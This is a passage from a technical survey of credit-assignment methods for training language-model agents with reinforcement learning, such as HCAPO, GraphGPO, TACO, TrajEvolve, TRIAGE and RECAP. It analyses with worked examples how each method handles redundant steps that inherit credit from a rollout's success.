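Another weakness of COCOA is that it credits each action with the reward that arrives at the same step, without any hindsight weighting. *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem with a 50-step task in which only the first action matters. The final reward is +0.02 if that action matches the situation and −0.02 if it doesn't. Every earlier step gives a reward of either −0.08 or +0.12 at random, whatever the agent does.

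COCOA gave the actions credit for random rewards and learned much more slowly than a corrected version, R-HCA, although both had the exact hindsight probabilities. R-HCA weights immediate rewards the same way as later ones, which reduced the variance of the gradient estimate from 5.99 to 0.11 in a test with a single choice and a noisy reward.

The correction does not affect the re-reading or the fix in the repair example, because neither earns an immediate reward. Ramesh and colleagues found that ordinary critic-based methods are preferable when informative feedback comes soon after the action. Hindsight is most useful when a long, noisy stretch separates the important decision from its result.

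### A language model as the hindsight judge

A language-model agent has too many possible actions for a program to list, and training a second model to predict them takes a lot of computation. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's own model instead. Its method, HCAPO, shows the model the state and the successful outcome, and measures the probability the model then assigns to the action the agent took. Scoring existing text is much faster than generating new text, and this stage took only 8.3 percent of the training time.

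The calculation departs from the original formula in an important way. HCAPO divides an action's hindsight score by the average score of all the actions in the same rollout, not by the action's own probability beforehand:

ρ = (hindsight score of the action) / (mean hindsight score in the rollout)

The method keeps ρ between a lower and an upper limit, then multiplies the discounted return by it. Tan and colleagues argue that the average can substitute for the prior probability π, but the two can differ greatly.

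Suppose the model's scores equal the exact hindsight probabilities in the repair example, which are 0.5 for re-reading, 1 for the right fix and 1 for submission. Dividing each score by their mean, 0.83, gives ratios of 0.6, 1.2 and 1.2. The true ratios of h to π are 1, 2.5 and 1. HCAPO correctly ranks re-reading below the fix, but it ranks submission as high as the fix because both have a hindsight probability of 1. If the agent had a fixed habit of re-reading, all three ratios would be 1, and HCAPO would rank the useless re-reading as high as the fix. A language model may recognize that re-reading is pointless and give it a lower score, but the credit then depends on the model's judgement rather than the probability formula.

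HCAPO also keeps the GRPO advantage and adds a normalized hindsight term to it. In successful rollouts, a rule that Tan and colleagues call "do-no-harm" sets any negative hindsight term to zero, so re-reading keeps its full inherited GRPO credit of +1.22. More useful steps can add a positive hindsight term to their GRPO credit, which raises their credit relative to re-reading but doesn't remove the misplaced credit.

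With a 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO succeeded in 91.4 percent of ALFWorld tasks and 73.8 percent of WebShop tasks. GRPO succeeded in 77.6 and 66.1 percent, and GiGPO in 90.8 and 72.8 percent. HCAPO's small lead over GiGPO is within the variation between runs. Tan and colleagues took the GRPO and GiGPO figures from earlier papers. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026) reports 75.0 percent for plain GRPO on WebShop with the same model, so the effect of implementation differences may be as large as HCAPO's reported gain over GRPO on that benchmark.

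There is better evidence that HCAPO reduced wasted steps. Its WebShop rollouts averaged about 5.8 steps by the end of training, compared with about 7.8 for GRPO. Tan and colleagues also report a fall in the share of "redundant" actions, which they define as those with a hindsight score of at most 0.9. But the same model produces both the actions and the scores, so the share could fall simply because the model became more confident. Rollout length is measured without these scores.

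### Baselines that include later events

An ordinary baseline V(s) depends only on what happened before the action. Mesnard and colleagues' Counterfactual Credit Assignment adds information Φ about later events, and the advantage estimate becomes

Â = R − V(s, Φ)

Suppose Φ records whether the agent eventually wrote the right fix. The baseline for re-reading is then 1 in a successful repair and 0 in a failed one, so the advantage of re-reading is 1 − 1 = 0 or 0 − 0 = 0. Re-reading therefore gets no credit for the later success, even in a single rollout.

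The estimate stays unbiased if Φ is independent of the action given the state, because the baseline then does not depend on the action. Re-reading meets this condition because the agent writes the right fix equally often whether or not it re-reads.

The independence condition fails for reading a file the agent has not yet seen, because reading it raises the chance of the right fix from 0.4 to 0.7. The agent has read the file in 64 percent of successful repairs, compared with 50 percent of all rollouts, so Φ contains information about the action. Subtracting the same baseline would give reading a credit of 0 in every rollout, although its true advantage is +0.15. The fix itself would also lose all its credit, because Φ includes which fix the agent wrote.

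The method therefore has to learn a summary of the future that leaves out the effects of the action. Alipov and colleagues describe a constraint that limits how much information about the action the summary can contain. If the constraint is too loose, useful actions lose credit they should receive. If it is too strict, the baseline removes little of the randomness that follows the action.

COMA, a method for training several cooperating agents, applies a similar idea to teammates who act at the same time. The baseline for one agent keeps the others' actions fixed and averages over its own alternatives:

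Aⁱ = Q(s, u) − Σ πⁱ(u′ | s) · Q(s, u with agent i's action replaced by u′)

Here u is the combined action of the team, and the sum runs over the actions u′ available to agent i. If one agent re-reads the file while another writes the right fix, the team succeeds whatever the first agent does, so the first agent receives 1 − 1 = 0 and the second receives 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If two agents each run a search and either search would have been enough, both receive 0 in that episode. The critic has to predict Q for action combinations that the team may never have tried, and errors in its predictions become errors in the credit.

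### Simulating an episode with some actions replaced

The Shapley method of Li, Lee and Bareinboim depends on what would have happened if various combinations of actions had been different. An episode of T actions has 2ᵀ combinations, too many to simulate, so the program draws M of them at random. It is more likely to draw combinations that replace very few actions or nearly all of them, because these have the largest weights in Shapley's formula. Each simulated episode contributes to every action's credit, with a different weight for each action.

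The simulation follows the recorded episode wherever it can:

1. If the program has chosen to replace an action, it draws a new one from the baseline policy. In training, this is the agent's own policy.
2. If it has chosen to keep an action and the simulated state matches the recorded one, it reuses the recorded action. If the states differ, the agent chooses again.
3. If both the state and the action match the record, it reuses the recorded reward and next state. Otherwise it draws new ones.

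Reusing recorded events removes luck from the comparison. If a coin toss gave the agent a reward of 1 in the recorded episode, and the replaced actions don't affect the toss, the simulated episode also gives a reward of 1 and the difference is zero. If the simulation tossed the coin again, the replaced actions would often appear to gain or lose a point.

Whether this protects re-reading from inherited credit depends on how a state is defined. If the state contains only the condition of the program, skipping the re-reading leads to the same state, so the simulation keeps the right fix and re-reading receives no credit. If the state also contains the agent's history, skipping the re-reading leads to a different state, and the agent has to choose a fix again. It chooses the right one only 40 percent of the time, so the recorded success seems to depend partly on the re-reading.

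We can work out the exact credit for the second case. Replacing the re-reading gives another re-reading half the time, so success remains certain in that half and has a 0.4 chance in the other. The expected loss is 1 − (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.3. Replacing the fix, with or without the re-reading, gives a loss of 0.6. Shapley's average over both orders is

(0.3 − 0) / 2 + (0.6 − 0.6) / 2 = 0.15

for re-reading and 0.45 for the fix. In a failed repair, re-reading receives −0.10, so its average credit is still 0. The method has inherited only a quarter of the credit that a simple baseline would give, but it has not eliminated it.

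Li, Lee and Bareinboim prove that their credit produces the same average policy update as the ordinary return, so it reduces noise without changing the goal. They tested it on a 100-step version of SkillLuck, the task with a skill route and a luck route. With no added noise, several older methods matched or exceeded theirs. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward, their method outperformed all the others, and REINFORCE and PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, both failed. Their method used one simulated episode for each real one, which doubled the number of steps per episode.

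Combinatorial Lock tests delayed rewards. The agent must make a series of correct choices to get a large reward at the end, but at every point it can take a shortcut that ends the episode and gives about half that reward. Every correct choice is necessary, so the task doesn't test how a method treats redundant actions. Li, Lee and Bareinboim started every method with one recorded success and varied the length from 5 to 25 choices.

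All the older methods had collapsed by the time the chain reached 15 choices. The Shapley method kept learning beyond 10, but only when combined with a procedure that replays important parts of past episodes. It also used 16 simulated episodes for each real one, and Li, Lee and Bareinboim concede that it had no advantage in the total amount of simulation. It performed worse on the longest chains, where random replacements almost always broke the sequence, so nearly every simulated episode earned no reward.

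### Merging rollouts into one map

Rollouts of the same task can reveal alternatives without any new simulation. One rollout may show that a room leads to the kitchen, and another that the kitchen contains the missing object. GraphGPO, the method of Cheng and colleagues, merges identical states from all rollouts of a task into one graph, with actions as links. It then finds the shortest known path from each state to success.

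If the path from the next state s′ has length d(s′) and the action has cost c, the action's score is

R^G = r · ω^(d(s′) + c)

where r is the reward for success and ω is a number between 0 and 1. The method compares this score with the scores of the other actions taken from the same state, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. If no known path leads from s′ to success, it sets d(s′) to one more than the longest known distance.

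Suppose that re-reading leaves the state of the repair unchanged, each action counts as one step, and ω = 0.9. Before the fix, success is two steps away. Re-reading uses one step and success is still two steps away, so its score is 0.9³ = 0.729. The right fix scores 0.9² = 0.81, and the wrong fix, which cannot lead to success, scores 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656. If we count each link once, the advantages are −0.04 for re-reading, +1.25 for the right fix and −1.20 for the wrong one. Re-reading receives this small penalty in both successful and failed rollouts.

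But the final estimate also adds the GRPO advantage, and in the experiments both parts have equal weight. Re-reading therefore receives 1.22 − 0.04 = +1.18 in a success, almost all of it inherited. When Cheng and colleagues left out the GRPO part, the success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 92.7 to 91.7 percent in ALFWorld and from 78.7 to 75.0 percent in WebShop. As in GiGPO, an action whose state occurs only once gets credit only from the GRPO part.

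Early in ALFWorld training, Cheng and colleagues found that about 65 percent of the steps in successful rollouts made no meaningful progress, while 22 percent of the steps in failed rollouts did make meaningful progress. Some of the steps that made no progress may still have been useful exploration.

GraphGPO can penalize such exploration. If one rollout happens to go straight to the countertop where the apple is, the shortest path includes that lucky guess, and looking in the fridge first seems like a detour, even if the agent had good reason to expect an apple there.

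Chance events cause a different error, because GraphGPO uses the shortest path to success however unlikely that path is. If a wrong fix passes an unreliable test even once, the graph contains a one-step path from that fix to success, and GraphGPO scores it as highly as the right fix in every rollout of the group. Cheng and colleagues exclude this case from their proofs by assuming a deterministic environment.

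The results fit that limitation. With the 7-billion-parameter model, GraphGPO succeeded in 95.3 percent of ALFWorld tasks and GiGPO in 94.3 percent, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. In Sokoban, a deterministic puzzle about pushing boxes, a different model reached 87.0 percent with GraphGPO and 76.9 percent with GiGPO. Building the graph and calculating the advantages took about 0.13 seconds per training iteration, compared with 217 seconds for generating the rollouts.

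### Asking for an answer before and after a tool call

When a tool helps an agent to answer a question, a short test can replace a full continuation. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, train agents that write code to crop or enlarge parts of an image. Just before the agent runs its code, the training program makes it give a short answer. It does this again after the agent has seen the result and reasoned about it. With scores of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, the value of the call is

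Δ = (score after the call) − (score before the call)

This number also controls which parts of the rollout receive the advantage from the final answer:

| Answer before | Answer after | Δ | Parts that receive the final-answer advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +2 | The whole rollout |
| Right | Right | 0 | Only the reasoning before the call |
| Right | Wrong | −2 | The code and the reasoning after it |
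| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | Only the reasoning before the call |

The second row deals directly with credit inheritance. If the agent already had the right answer, the tool call gets no credit for it.

A separate part of the training signal partly undoes this. TACO also subtracts the group's average from Δ, divides by the standard deviation and applies the result to the whole rollout, unless the call was misleading. A redundant call therefore receives 0 only if the group's average is 0. If seven of eight rollouts contain redundant calls and the eighth contains a call that turns a right answer into a wrong one, the average is −0.25 and each redundant call receives about +0.38. If the eighth call is useful instead, each redundant call receives about −0.38. Li, Lee and Bareinboim avoid this problem in their own training by dividing by the standard deviation without subtracting the average, so zero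 credit stays zero.

The test before the call also differs slightly from skipping the tool, because it makes the agent answer immediately, whereas the later test comes after more reasoning. If the agent uses the extra reasoning after a useless crop to correct itself, the crop gets the credit. A fairer comparison would let the agent continue reasoning without the tool.

When an agent makes several calls, the second test comes only after the last call. A useful crop followed by three pointless ones produces a single Δ of +2 for the whole sequence, so the pointless crops inherit credit from the useful one. Testing after every call would separate their effects but require one more short answer per call.

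The trained agent averaged 68.1 percent on twelve image-understanding benchmarks, while the best of the other tool-using agents that Feng, Wu and colleagues compared it with averaged 63.7 percent. Those agents came from other research groups with their own training data and procedures, so the 4.4-point gap is not due to credit assignment alone.

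## Checking each step for whether it was needed

A training program can also evaluate each step of a finished rollout. It can delete a step and replay the rest, have a language model classify what the step achieved, or trace which earlier steps the final answer relied on. It then uses the resulting label or score for each step to adjust the advantage estimate. Even a correct label may remove little of the inherited credit, depending on how the program uses it.

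### Deleting a step and replaying the rest

TrajEvolve, the method of Wen and colleagues, tests the steps of a successful rollout in the environment itself. Beginning with the first step, the program does the following:

1. It deletes the step and finds the later actions that the environment no longer allows. These are the step's *dependent steps*.
2. It replays the rollout without the step, without its dependent steps and without anything it has already marked as redundant.
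3. If the task still succeeds, it marks the step and its dependent steps as redundant. Otherwise it marks the step as necessary.

It then moves on to the next step that has no label yet.

In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to put a clean knife on a side table. It went to a drawer, opened it and found nothing, then went to a second drawer, opened it and found a spoon. It then went to a countertop, took a knife, went to the sink, cleaned the knife, went to the side table and put the knife down. When the program deletes the trip to the first drawer, the agent can no longer open that drawer, so the program removes both actions. The other eight actions still complete the task, so the two removed actions count as redundant. The same happens with the second drawer, so two replays identify four redundant actions.

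Deleting any of the other six steps makes the task fail. Without the trip to the countertop, the agent can't take, clean or put down the knife. If the agent skips the cleaning, every later action still runs, but the knife on the side table is dirty. The program therefore has to check both whether the actions can run and whether the task succeeds.

The order of the deletions affects the labels. In the clothes example, the program reaches the walk to the bathroom before the walk back. Once the first walk is deleted, the walk back is either impossible or pointless, so both count as redundant. If the program had started from the end, it would have deleted only the walk back, the task would have failed, and the program would have marked that walk as necessary.

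Checking from the first step onward causes a different mistake when either of two steps is enough. Suppose the tests in our program repair need a library, and the agent installs it with one package manager and then again with another. The checking program deletes the first install, the replay succeeds, and it marks that install as redundant. It then deletes the second as well, the tests fail, and it marks the second install as necessary. If the agent makes each install with probability 0.5, the numbers are the same as for the two searches earlier, so the install marked redundant has a true advantage of +0.25 and the one marked necessary has 0. Working backwards would swap the labels.

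Deleting steps one at a time can miss a pair of useless steps, whichever is tried first. If an agent presses a light switch twice, deleting either press leaves the light in the wrong state, so both presses count as necessary even though deleting them together would change nothing. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a failed replay does not prove that the deleted step was necessary.

### Steps that only gather information

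A replay with fixed later actions cannot show whether a step that only gathers information was needed, so Wen and colleagues mark all such steps as necessary by default. Re-reading a file is one of these steps, so their method exempts the action we want to test.

The exemption also has a drawback, because every necessary step receives a bonus of 0.5 on top of the rollout's advantage. Re-reading, the fix and submission in a successful repair would each rise from 1.22 to 1.72, so re-reading would keep all of its inherited credit and gain another 0.5.

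It is also debatable which actions only gather information. In ALFWorld, the method exempts "examine" but treats going to a drawer and opening it as changes to the environment, even though the agent opened the drawers to look for the knife. The annotators in *TRIAGE* generally classified a first look into a container as useful exploration, even when the object was not there. Replay makes this kind of search look redundant because the later recorded actions already lead to the right countertop.

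These labels can still be useful over many tasks. A search counts as necessary whenever the drawer holds the object, so the agent can learn to try the more likely places first. But a single label cannot show whether a search was reasonable given what the agent knew at the time.

### What TrajEvolve does with the labels

Besides the bonus for necessary steps, the method subtracts a penalty from the reward of a successful rollout:

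R̃ = R − αρ

Here ρ is the share of redundant steps, which is 0.4 in the knife rollout, and α is 1. The paper's main text sets the reward for success at 1, but its training settings put it at 10. The penalty would remove 40 percent of a reward of 1 and 4 percent of a reward of 10.

Under Wen and colleagues' formula, the four drawer actions receive no bonus but still share the advantage of the whole rollout. If that advantage is +1, each drawer action receives +1 and each necessary step receives +1.5, although Wen and colleagues write that the drawer actions receive no credit.

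The penalty matters most once the agent always succeeds. Under plain GRPO, every rollout in a group then gets the same reward and zero advantage, so the agent keeps taking the wasted steps it has learned. With the penalty, a successful rollout without wasted steps still gets a higher reward than one with them. If half the rollouts in such a group have ρ = 0.4 and the other half have ρ = 0, dividing by the standard deviation makes their advantages −1 and +1 for any positive α.

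The method also edits old rollouts for training, a process Wen and colleagues call trajectory evolution. Every five iterations, the program cuts redundant steps from some successes, corrects malformed actions, and lets the agent retry some failures from just before the first error. It then runs the edited versions in the environment and trains on those that succeed.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, TrajEvolve succeeded in 95.3 percent of ALFWorld tasks and 82.0 percent of WebShop tasks, compared with 88.3 and 68.8 percent for GiGPO. On WebShop, however, the strongest older method in the comparison was RLOO, which reached 76.0 percent and, like the related method GRPO, has no critic. The ALFWorld lead depends on how GiGPO is implemented, since Cheng and colleagues obtained 94.3 percent from it with a model of the same size.

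Successful ALFWorld rollouts averaged 7.9 steps with TrajEvolve, 8.8 with GiGPO and 11.3 with GRPO. On WebShop the averages were 5.2, 5.3 and 12.6, so TrajEvolve's rollouts were only 0.1 steps shorter than GiGPO's. When Wen and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time, success fell further without the edited rollouts than without the step-level credit. Adding edited rollouts as training examples therefore seems to matter more than changing the credit, though the labels also determine which steps the program cuts from those rollouts.

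In ScienceWorld, a simulation of school experiments, many steps only observe or measure. TrajEvolve succeeded on 95.3 percent of tasks, GiGPO on 93.0 percent and GRPO on 92.2 percent. These figures, and those for unfamiliar variants of the tasks, are all consistent with a test of 128 tasks. TrajEvolve's lead over GiGPO would then be three tasks.

The whole procedure takes about 1.5 times as long per training step as GRPO. The replays need no language model, but they need a successful rollout to start from and an environment in which the same actions always lead to the same states. For failed rollouts, the method uses a small model trained on the replay labels to look for the first mistake. Its judgements on failures agreed with GPT-5.2's about 85 percent of the time in ALFWorld and 77 percent in WebShop.

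Wen and colleagues also prove that, without edited rollouts, the number of iterations needed to halve the rate of redundant steps grows exponentially with the length of the task. The proof assumes that redundancy falls only when a group contains a rollout with no redundant steps. Suppose a rollout has 30 steps, each redundant with probability 0.2. About one rollout in 800 then has no redundant steps, and about 1 percent of groups of eight contain such a rollout. The exponential growth comes from this assumption, which the method's own reward does not satisfy. The penalty is larger for a rollout with eight redundant steps than for one with four, so nearly every group provides some signal.

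### Having a language model assign roles

*TRIAGE* needs no replay. A language model, called the judge, reads the task, one step and up to five steps on either side of it, but not the final result. It assigns the step one of the four roles introduced earlier. Each role has a fixed value, which the method multiplies by a weight λ and adds to the GRPO advantage. (This λ has nothing to do with the λ in GAE.) In ALFWorld and WebShop, the weight is 0.2:

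| Role | Fixed value | Added to the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive progress | +1 | +0.2 |
| Useful exploration | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| No progress | −0.1 | −0.02 |
| Regression | −0.5 | −0.1 |

The program then rescales the advantages across the batch.

Re-reading a known file counts as regression. Before the rescaling, its credit falls from 1.22 to 1.12 in a successful repair and from −0.82 to −0.92 in a failed one. In the successful repair, re-reading therefore keeps more than nine tenths of its inherited credit. In a group of eight with both successes and failures, a success has an advantage of at least +0.38, so deducting 0.1 could never make it negative. The paper describes regression as "suppressed even when it appears in an otherwise successful trajectory", but that description is too strong for any single rollout.

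But the inherited credit averages to zero over many rollouts, so re-reading receives −0.1 on average because of the deduction. The method leaves most of the misplaced credit in place and in effect adds a small penalty only for steps that the judge considers useless or harmful.

With this small penalty, a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 79.6 to 87.5 percent in ALFWorld and from 70.1 to 77.2 percent in WebShop, averaged over ten runs. Completed rollouts were 10.4 and 14.8 percent shorter, respectively, than with GRPO. The judge nearly doubled the time per training step, so the paper also tested GRPO with twice as many steps. GRPO then reached 83.7 and 73.4 percent, so longer training alone could account for about half of the improvement.

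Most of the benefit came from the penalty for regression. Without it, the success rates were 81.4 and 73.1 percent. Without the bonus for exploration, they were 85.8 and 75.5 percent. When the same judge gave each step a single progress score between −1 and 1 instead of a role, the rates were 84.8 and 72.1 percent.

The method helps only if the judge is accurate enough, however. When the judge answered without first writing out its reasoning, the success rate fell to 76.8 percent in ALFWorld and 65.4 percent in WebShop, below plain GRPO in both. The paper compared the judge's labels with human labels for 135 steps from 18 rollouts. Regression was harder to detect in successful rollouts, where the later success gives such steps undeserved credit. The judge's F1 score there, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms, was 29 without written reasoning and 86 with it, compared with 81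 and 92 in failed rollouts.

The score of 86 is weaker evidence than it looks. All 35 examples of regression in successful rollouts came from three rollouts, and 15 of them were the repeated fridge inspections in the apple task. On the three WebShop rollouts, the judge agreed with the human label on only 17 of 30 steps. In both successful ones, it classified the purchase that completed the task as regression.

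Training on WebShop improved despite such errors. The agent can't succeed without buying something, so a deduction of 0.1 is unlikely to stop it from making the purchase. A rise in the success rate therefore doesn't show that the individual labels were right.

### Tracing the answer back through the reasoning

Written reasoning in mathematics has no environment in which to replay actions, but the text often shows which earlier steps a conclusion uses. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RECAP, a method that turns these dependencies into credit. A language model reads a solution and marks three kinds of link between steps. A *support* link means the later step needs the earlier one, a *context* link means the earlier step helps but is not required, and a *restatement* link means the later step only repeats the earlier one.

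The final answer starts with a credit of 1. Each step passes its credit back to the steps it depends on, in proportion to the weights of the links. The credit of step i, which Zhou and colleagues call its structural responsibility, is

resp(i) = Σⱼ (γᵢⱼ / Wⱼ) · resp(j)

The sum runs over the later steps j that depend on step i, γᵢⱼ is the weight of the link from i to j, and Wⱼ is the total weight of all links into step j. Support links have a weight of 1, context links 0.5 or 0.75 depending on the model, and restatements 0.

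Suppose a solution to x² = 9 has to give the positive root. The first step finds the roots 3 and −3, the second repeats them, and the third chooses 3. All of the third step's credit goes to the first step and none to the second. If a step had a support link of weight 1 and a context link of weight 0.5 coming into it, two thirds of its credit would go to the source of the support link and one third to the source of the context link.

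A wrong step can also support a lot of later reasoning, so RECAP adds a second measure, *step efficacy*. This is the change in the log-probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, averaged over the answer's tokens, when the step is added to the text. With Δᵢ for this change and A for the GRPO advantage, the step's score is

Mᵢ = resp(i) · exp(α · sign(A) · Δᵢ)

The sign makes a helpful step gain more in a success and lose less in a failure. The program divides each score by the average score in the rollout, weighted by tokens, to obtain a weight wᵢ. The final advantage is

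Aᵢ = [(1 − β) + βwᵢ] · A

where β is 0.3. A step on which nothing depends has a weight of zero and therefore keeps 70 percent of the GRPO advantage.

Zhou and colleagues tested RECAP on two 7-billion-parameter models. The second, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, writes much longer reasoning than the first. Each cell gives the result for GRPO and then for RECAP:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-Math | Tokens, Qwen2.5-Math | Accuracy, R1-Distill | Tokens, R1-Distill |
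|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.4 → 87.7 | 354 → 246 | 90.1 → 92.1 | 518 → 599 |
| MATH-500 | 72.2 → 74.2 | 641 → 524 | 82.3 → 87.4 | 1,347 → 1,513 |
| AIME 2024 | 24.2 → 26.7 | 1,529 → 1,401 | 39.2 → 44.2 | 4,856 → 4,895 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.8 → 12.5 | 1,405 → 1,098 | 25.4 → 30.8 | 4,432 → 4,659 |

On Qwen2.5-Math, RECAP used 8 to 31 percent fewer tokens than GRPO and was more accurate. On R1-Distill it was also more accurate, but its answers were 1 to 16 percent longer than GRPO's. The AIME tests have 30 problems each, so a gain of 2.5 points equals less than one more problem solved. The paper reports results from a single training seed, so we don't know how much the differences would vary between training runs.

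There is good reason to doubt that the shorter answers came from identifying redundant steps. In one control, Zhou and colleagues shuffled the responsibility scores among the steps of each rollout. On the Qwen model, the results over all four benchmarks were:

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 79.0 | 466 |
| Full RECAP | 81.9 | 352 |
| Without responsibility | 78.3 | 459 |
| Without efficacy | 81.3 | 370 |
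| Shuffled responsibility | 79.1 | 340 |

We calculated the GRPO row by averaging its benchmark results, weighted by the number of problems. The same method reproduces the paper's averages for RECAP. With shuffled scores, the model gave slightly shorter answers than with correct ones, and its accuracy was about the same as GRPO's. Crediting the right steps therefore seems to have improved accuracy, while uneven credit of almost any kind seems to have shortened the answers. Zhou and colleagues mention the shorter answers but do not explain why crediting the wrong steps would shorten them.

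They also counted *dead ends*, steps from which no chain of links leads to the final answer. These made up 20 to 25 percent of the steps after GRPO training and 5 to 6 percent after RECAP. The figures were similar whichever of three language models drew the links. Only one of the three had also supplied the links for training, so the drop is not just an adaptation to that model's way of drawing links. The paper doesn't give this count for the shuffled version, so these figures don't show whether correct links caused the drop.

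A dead end in the graph may still have been a reasonable step. The agent may have tried a sensible approach before abandoning it, and a check that finds no error often leads nowhere. Of the two checks in the geometry solution that Du and colleagues studied, probably only the one that uncovered the sign error would get credit under the graph method. As with the drawers, the label depends on what the agent found, which it could not have known before looking.

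The links are also uncertain. Zhou and colleagues found that the training annotator agreed with the majority of three other language models on 77 percent of the possible links. Its F1 score was 83 for support, 51 for restatement and 35 for context. If the annotator mistakes a restatement for support, a useless repetition receives credit.

### Why a correct step may be useless

A process reward model learns to score intermediate steps, so it can score a new rollout without replaying it or drawing a graph. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., OpenAI, 2023) trained such a model on human labels for whether each step in a solution was correct. *Math-Shepherd* later replaced the human labels by scoring each step on whether continuations sampled from it reached the right answer.

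Scores of this kind show whether a solution is still on track. In the repair example, the chance of success is 0.4 after the re-reading, 1 after the right fix and 1 after submission. If the agent re-read the file after the fix, that step would also score 1. A method that added up these scores as rewards would give the agent an extra reward of 1 for every unnecessary step it took once success was certain.

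*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur et al., 2024) proposes to fix this by scoring how much each step changes the chance of success. The three steps then score 0, 0.6 and 0, which are their true advantages, and looking at the file again scores 0. The change is measured under a second policy, the *prover*, which may differ from the policy being trained. A different prover can show that a step matters even if the agent never omits it. For example, submitting scores 0 for an agent that always submits but 0.5 for a prover that submits only half the time.

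The choice of prover also affects how redundant steps are scored. A prover that often fails to recall a file's contents would be more likely to succeed after re-reading it, so re-reading would get a positive score even if the agent in training could recall the file perfectly.

*PRMBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Song and colleagues, tests process reward models on several kinds of flaw, including unnecessary steps inserted into a solution. A model that judges only correctness can fail to flag these steps even if all its judgments are right, because an unnecessary step can still be correct.

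Two of the results above show how progress scores perform on their own. In *TRIAGE*, the judge that gave a single progress score raised success by 5.2 points over GRPO in ALFWorld, but by only 2.0 points in WebShop, less than the standard deviation between runs. RECAP without responsibility used only efficacy, which measures progress towards the correct answer. It was no more accurate than GRPO, and its outputs were hardly any shorter.

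The second result is not a fair test of Setlur and colleagues' proposal, because in RECAP efficacy multiplies the GRPO advantage instead of replacing it. A step that makes no progress has a multiplier of exp(0) = 1 before RECAP divides by the average, so it keeps most of its inherited credit, whereas it would receive none if progress were the only reward.

### How much a sentence affects the answer

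Researchers use related tests to explain how a reasoning model reached its answer. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues stopped a model just before a sentence and let it continue many times. They compared the final answers that followed the original sentence with those that followed a sentence of different meaning. Sentences that set out a plan, or that expressed doubt and reconsidered earlier work, tended to have the largest effects on the answer.

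This test is closer to branching than to deletion and replay because the model can adapt to the change, so it can also be used on steps that only gather information. But adaptation can also hide a sentence's importance. If the model leaves out a key idea and then writes it three lines later, the answer stays the same and the original sentence seems not to matter. As with the two installs, a small effect does not show that the sentence was safe to remove. *Thought Branches* (2025), a follow-up study, addresses this problem by resampling again whenever similar content reappears.

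### Smaller errors and the wrong direction

*TRIAGE* proves that if its role values correlate positively with the correction each step's GRPO estimate needs, then adding them with a small enough weight reduces the mean squared error between the estimates and the true advantages. The proof is sound, but a smaller error does not guarantee better training.

In the repair example, the prompt average gives re-reading +0.6 in 40 percent of rollouts and −0.4 in the rest. The true advantage is 0, so the mean squared error is

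0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24

An estimator that always gave re-reading +0.1 and skipping it 0 would have a mean squared error of only 0.01 for re-reading, 1/24 of the prompt average's. But its error is systematic, so it would push the agent towards re-reading in every rollout, whereas the push from the prompt average cancels out across rollouts.

The role values change the average update, and whether the change is an improvement depends on the values and the judge. The paper also argues that role labels are permissible baselines, which would leave the average update unchanged, but a baseline cannot depend on the action, and a role label does. The label can also depend on up to five later steps.

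Suppose the agent can either re-read the file or write a fix immediately, and the judge makes no mistakes. Re-reading receives −0.1. Writing a fix receives +0.2 if it is right, which happens 40% of the time, and −0.1 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × (−0.1) = +0.02. Training therefore discourages re-reading, although its true advantage is zero. This bias is useful if the goal is shorter rollouts.

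The bias of TrajEvolve goes the other way in this case. Re-reading always receives the bonus of 0.5, because it counts as necessary in a success and comes before the first mistake in a failure. Writing a fix at once receives the bonus only when the fix is right, so it averages 0.2. A method that Wen and colleagues designed to remove redundant steps would encourage this one. (We assume that its small model recognizes the wrong fix as the first mistake.)

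Role values can also make training favour a worse action. Suppose an agent holding the apple can walk straight to the bin and succeed 90 percent of the time, or first open a cabinet it has not yet seen and succeed 88 percent of the time. If it chooses each option half the time, the walk has an advantage about 0.06 higher on GRPO's scale. But if the judge labels the walk as no progress and opening the cabinet as useful exploration, the cabinet gains 0.12 relative to the walk. Training then favours the cabinet, and more rollouts would not correct this. The judge in *TRIAGE* did label one such final walk as no progress. Because the role values are small, they can reverse only small differences like this one.

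RECAP multiplies credit instead of adding to it, which causes a subtler bias. Suppose that after writing a fix, the agent either submits at once or re-reads the file first. Nothing depends on the re-reading, so it keeps 70 percent of the GRPO advantage, while submitting at once keeps all of it. If efficacy has no effect on either step, the credit is:

| Situation | Credit for submitting at once | Credit for re-reading first |
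|---|---|---|
| After the right fix | +1.22 | +0.86 |
| After a wrong fix | −0.82 | −0.57 |

As with division by the length of the rollout, training discourages re-reading after the right fix but encourages it after a wrong one. More generally, let w be the weight of a redundant step and w′ the weight of the useful step that the agent could take instead. If both lead to the same chance of success V(s), and the average return for the prompt is μ, their average credits differ by

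(w − w′) · (V(s) − μ)

When w is smaller than w′, the redundant step loses where the agent is doing better than average and gains where it is doing worse. Zhou and colleagues report benchmark lengths for right and wrong answers combined, so we cannot tell from their figures whether RECAP made wrong answers longer.

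## Choosing a correction and testing whether it worked

If a trained agent keeps re-reading files it already knows, removing the inherited credit may not stop it, because a zero advantage neither strengthens nor weakens an existing habit. The correction has to make a useless step worth less than skipping it, without doing the same to useful steps. The simplest way is to penalize every step, which takes one line of code and doesn't require knowing which steps are redundant.

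### Charging for each step

If each action in the repair example reduces the return by 0.02, the true advantages become −0.01 for re-reading and +0.01 for skipping it, because the agent re-reads half the time.

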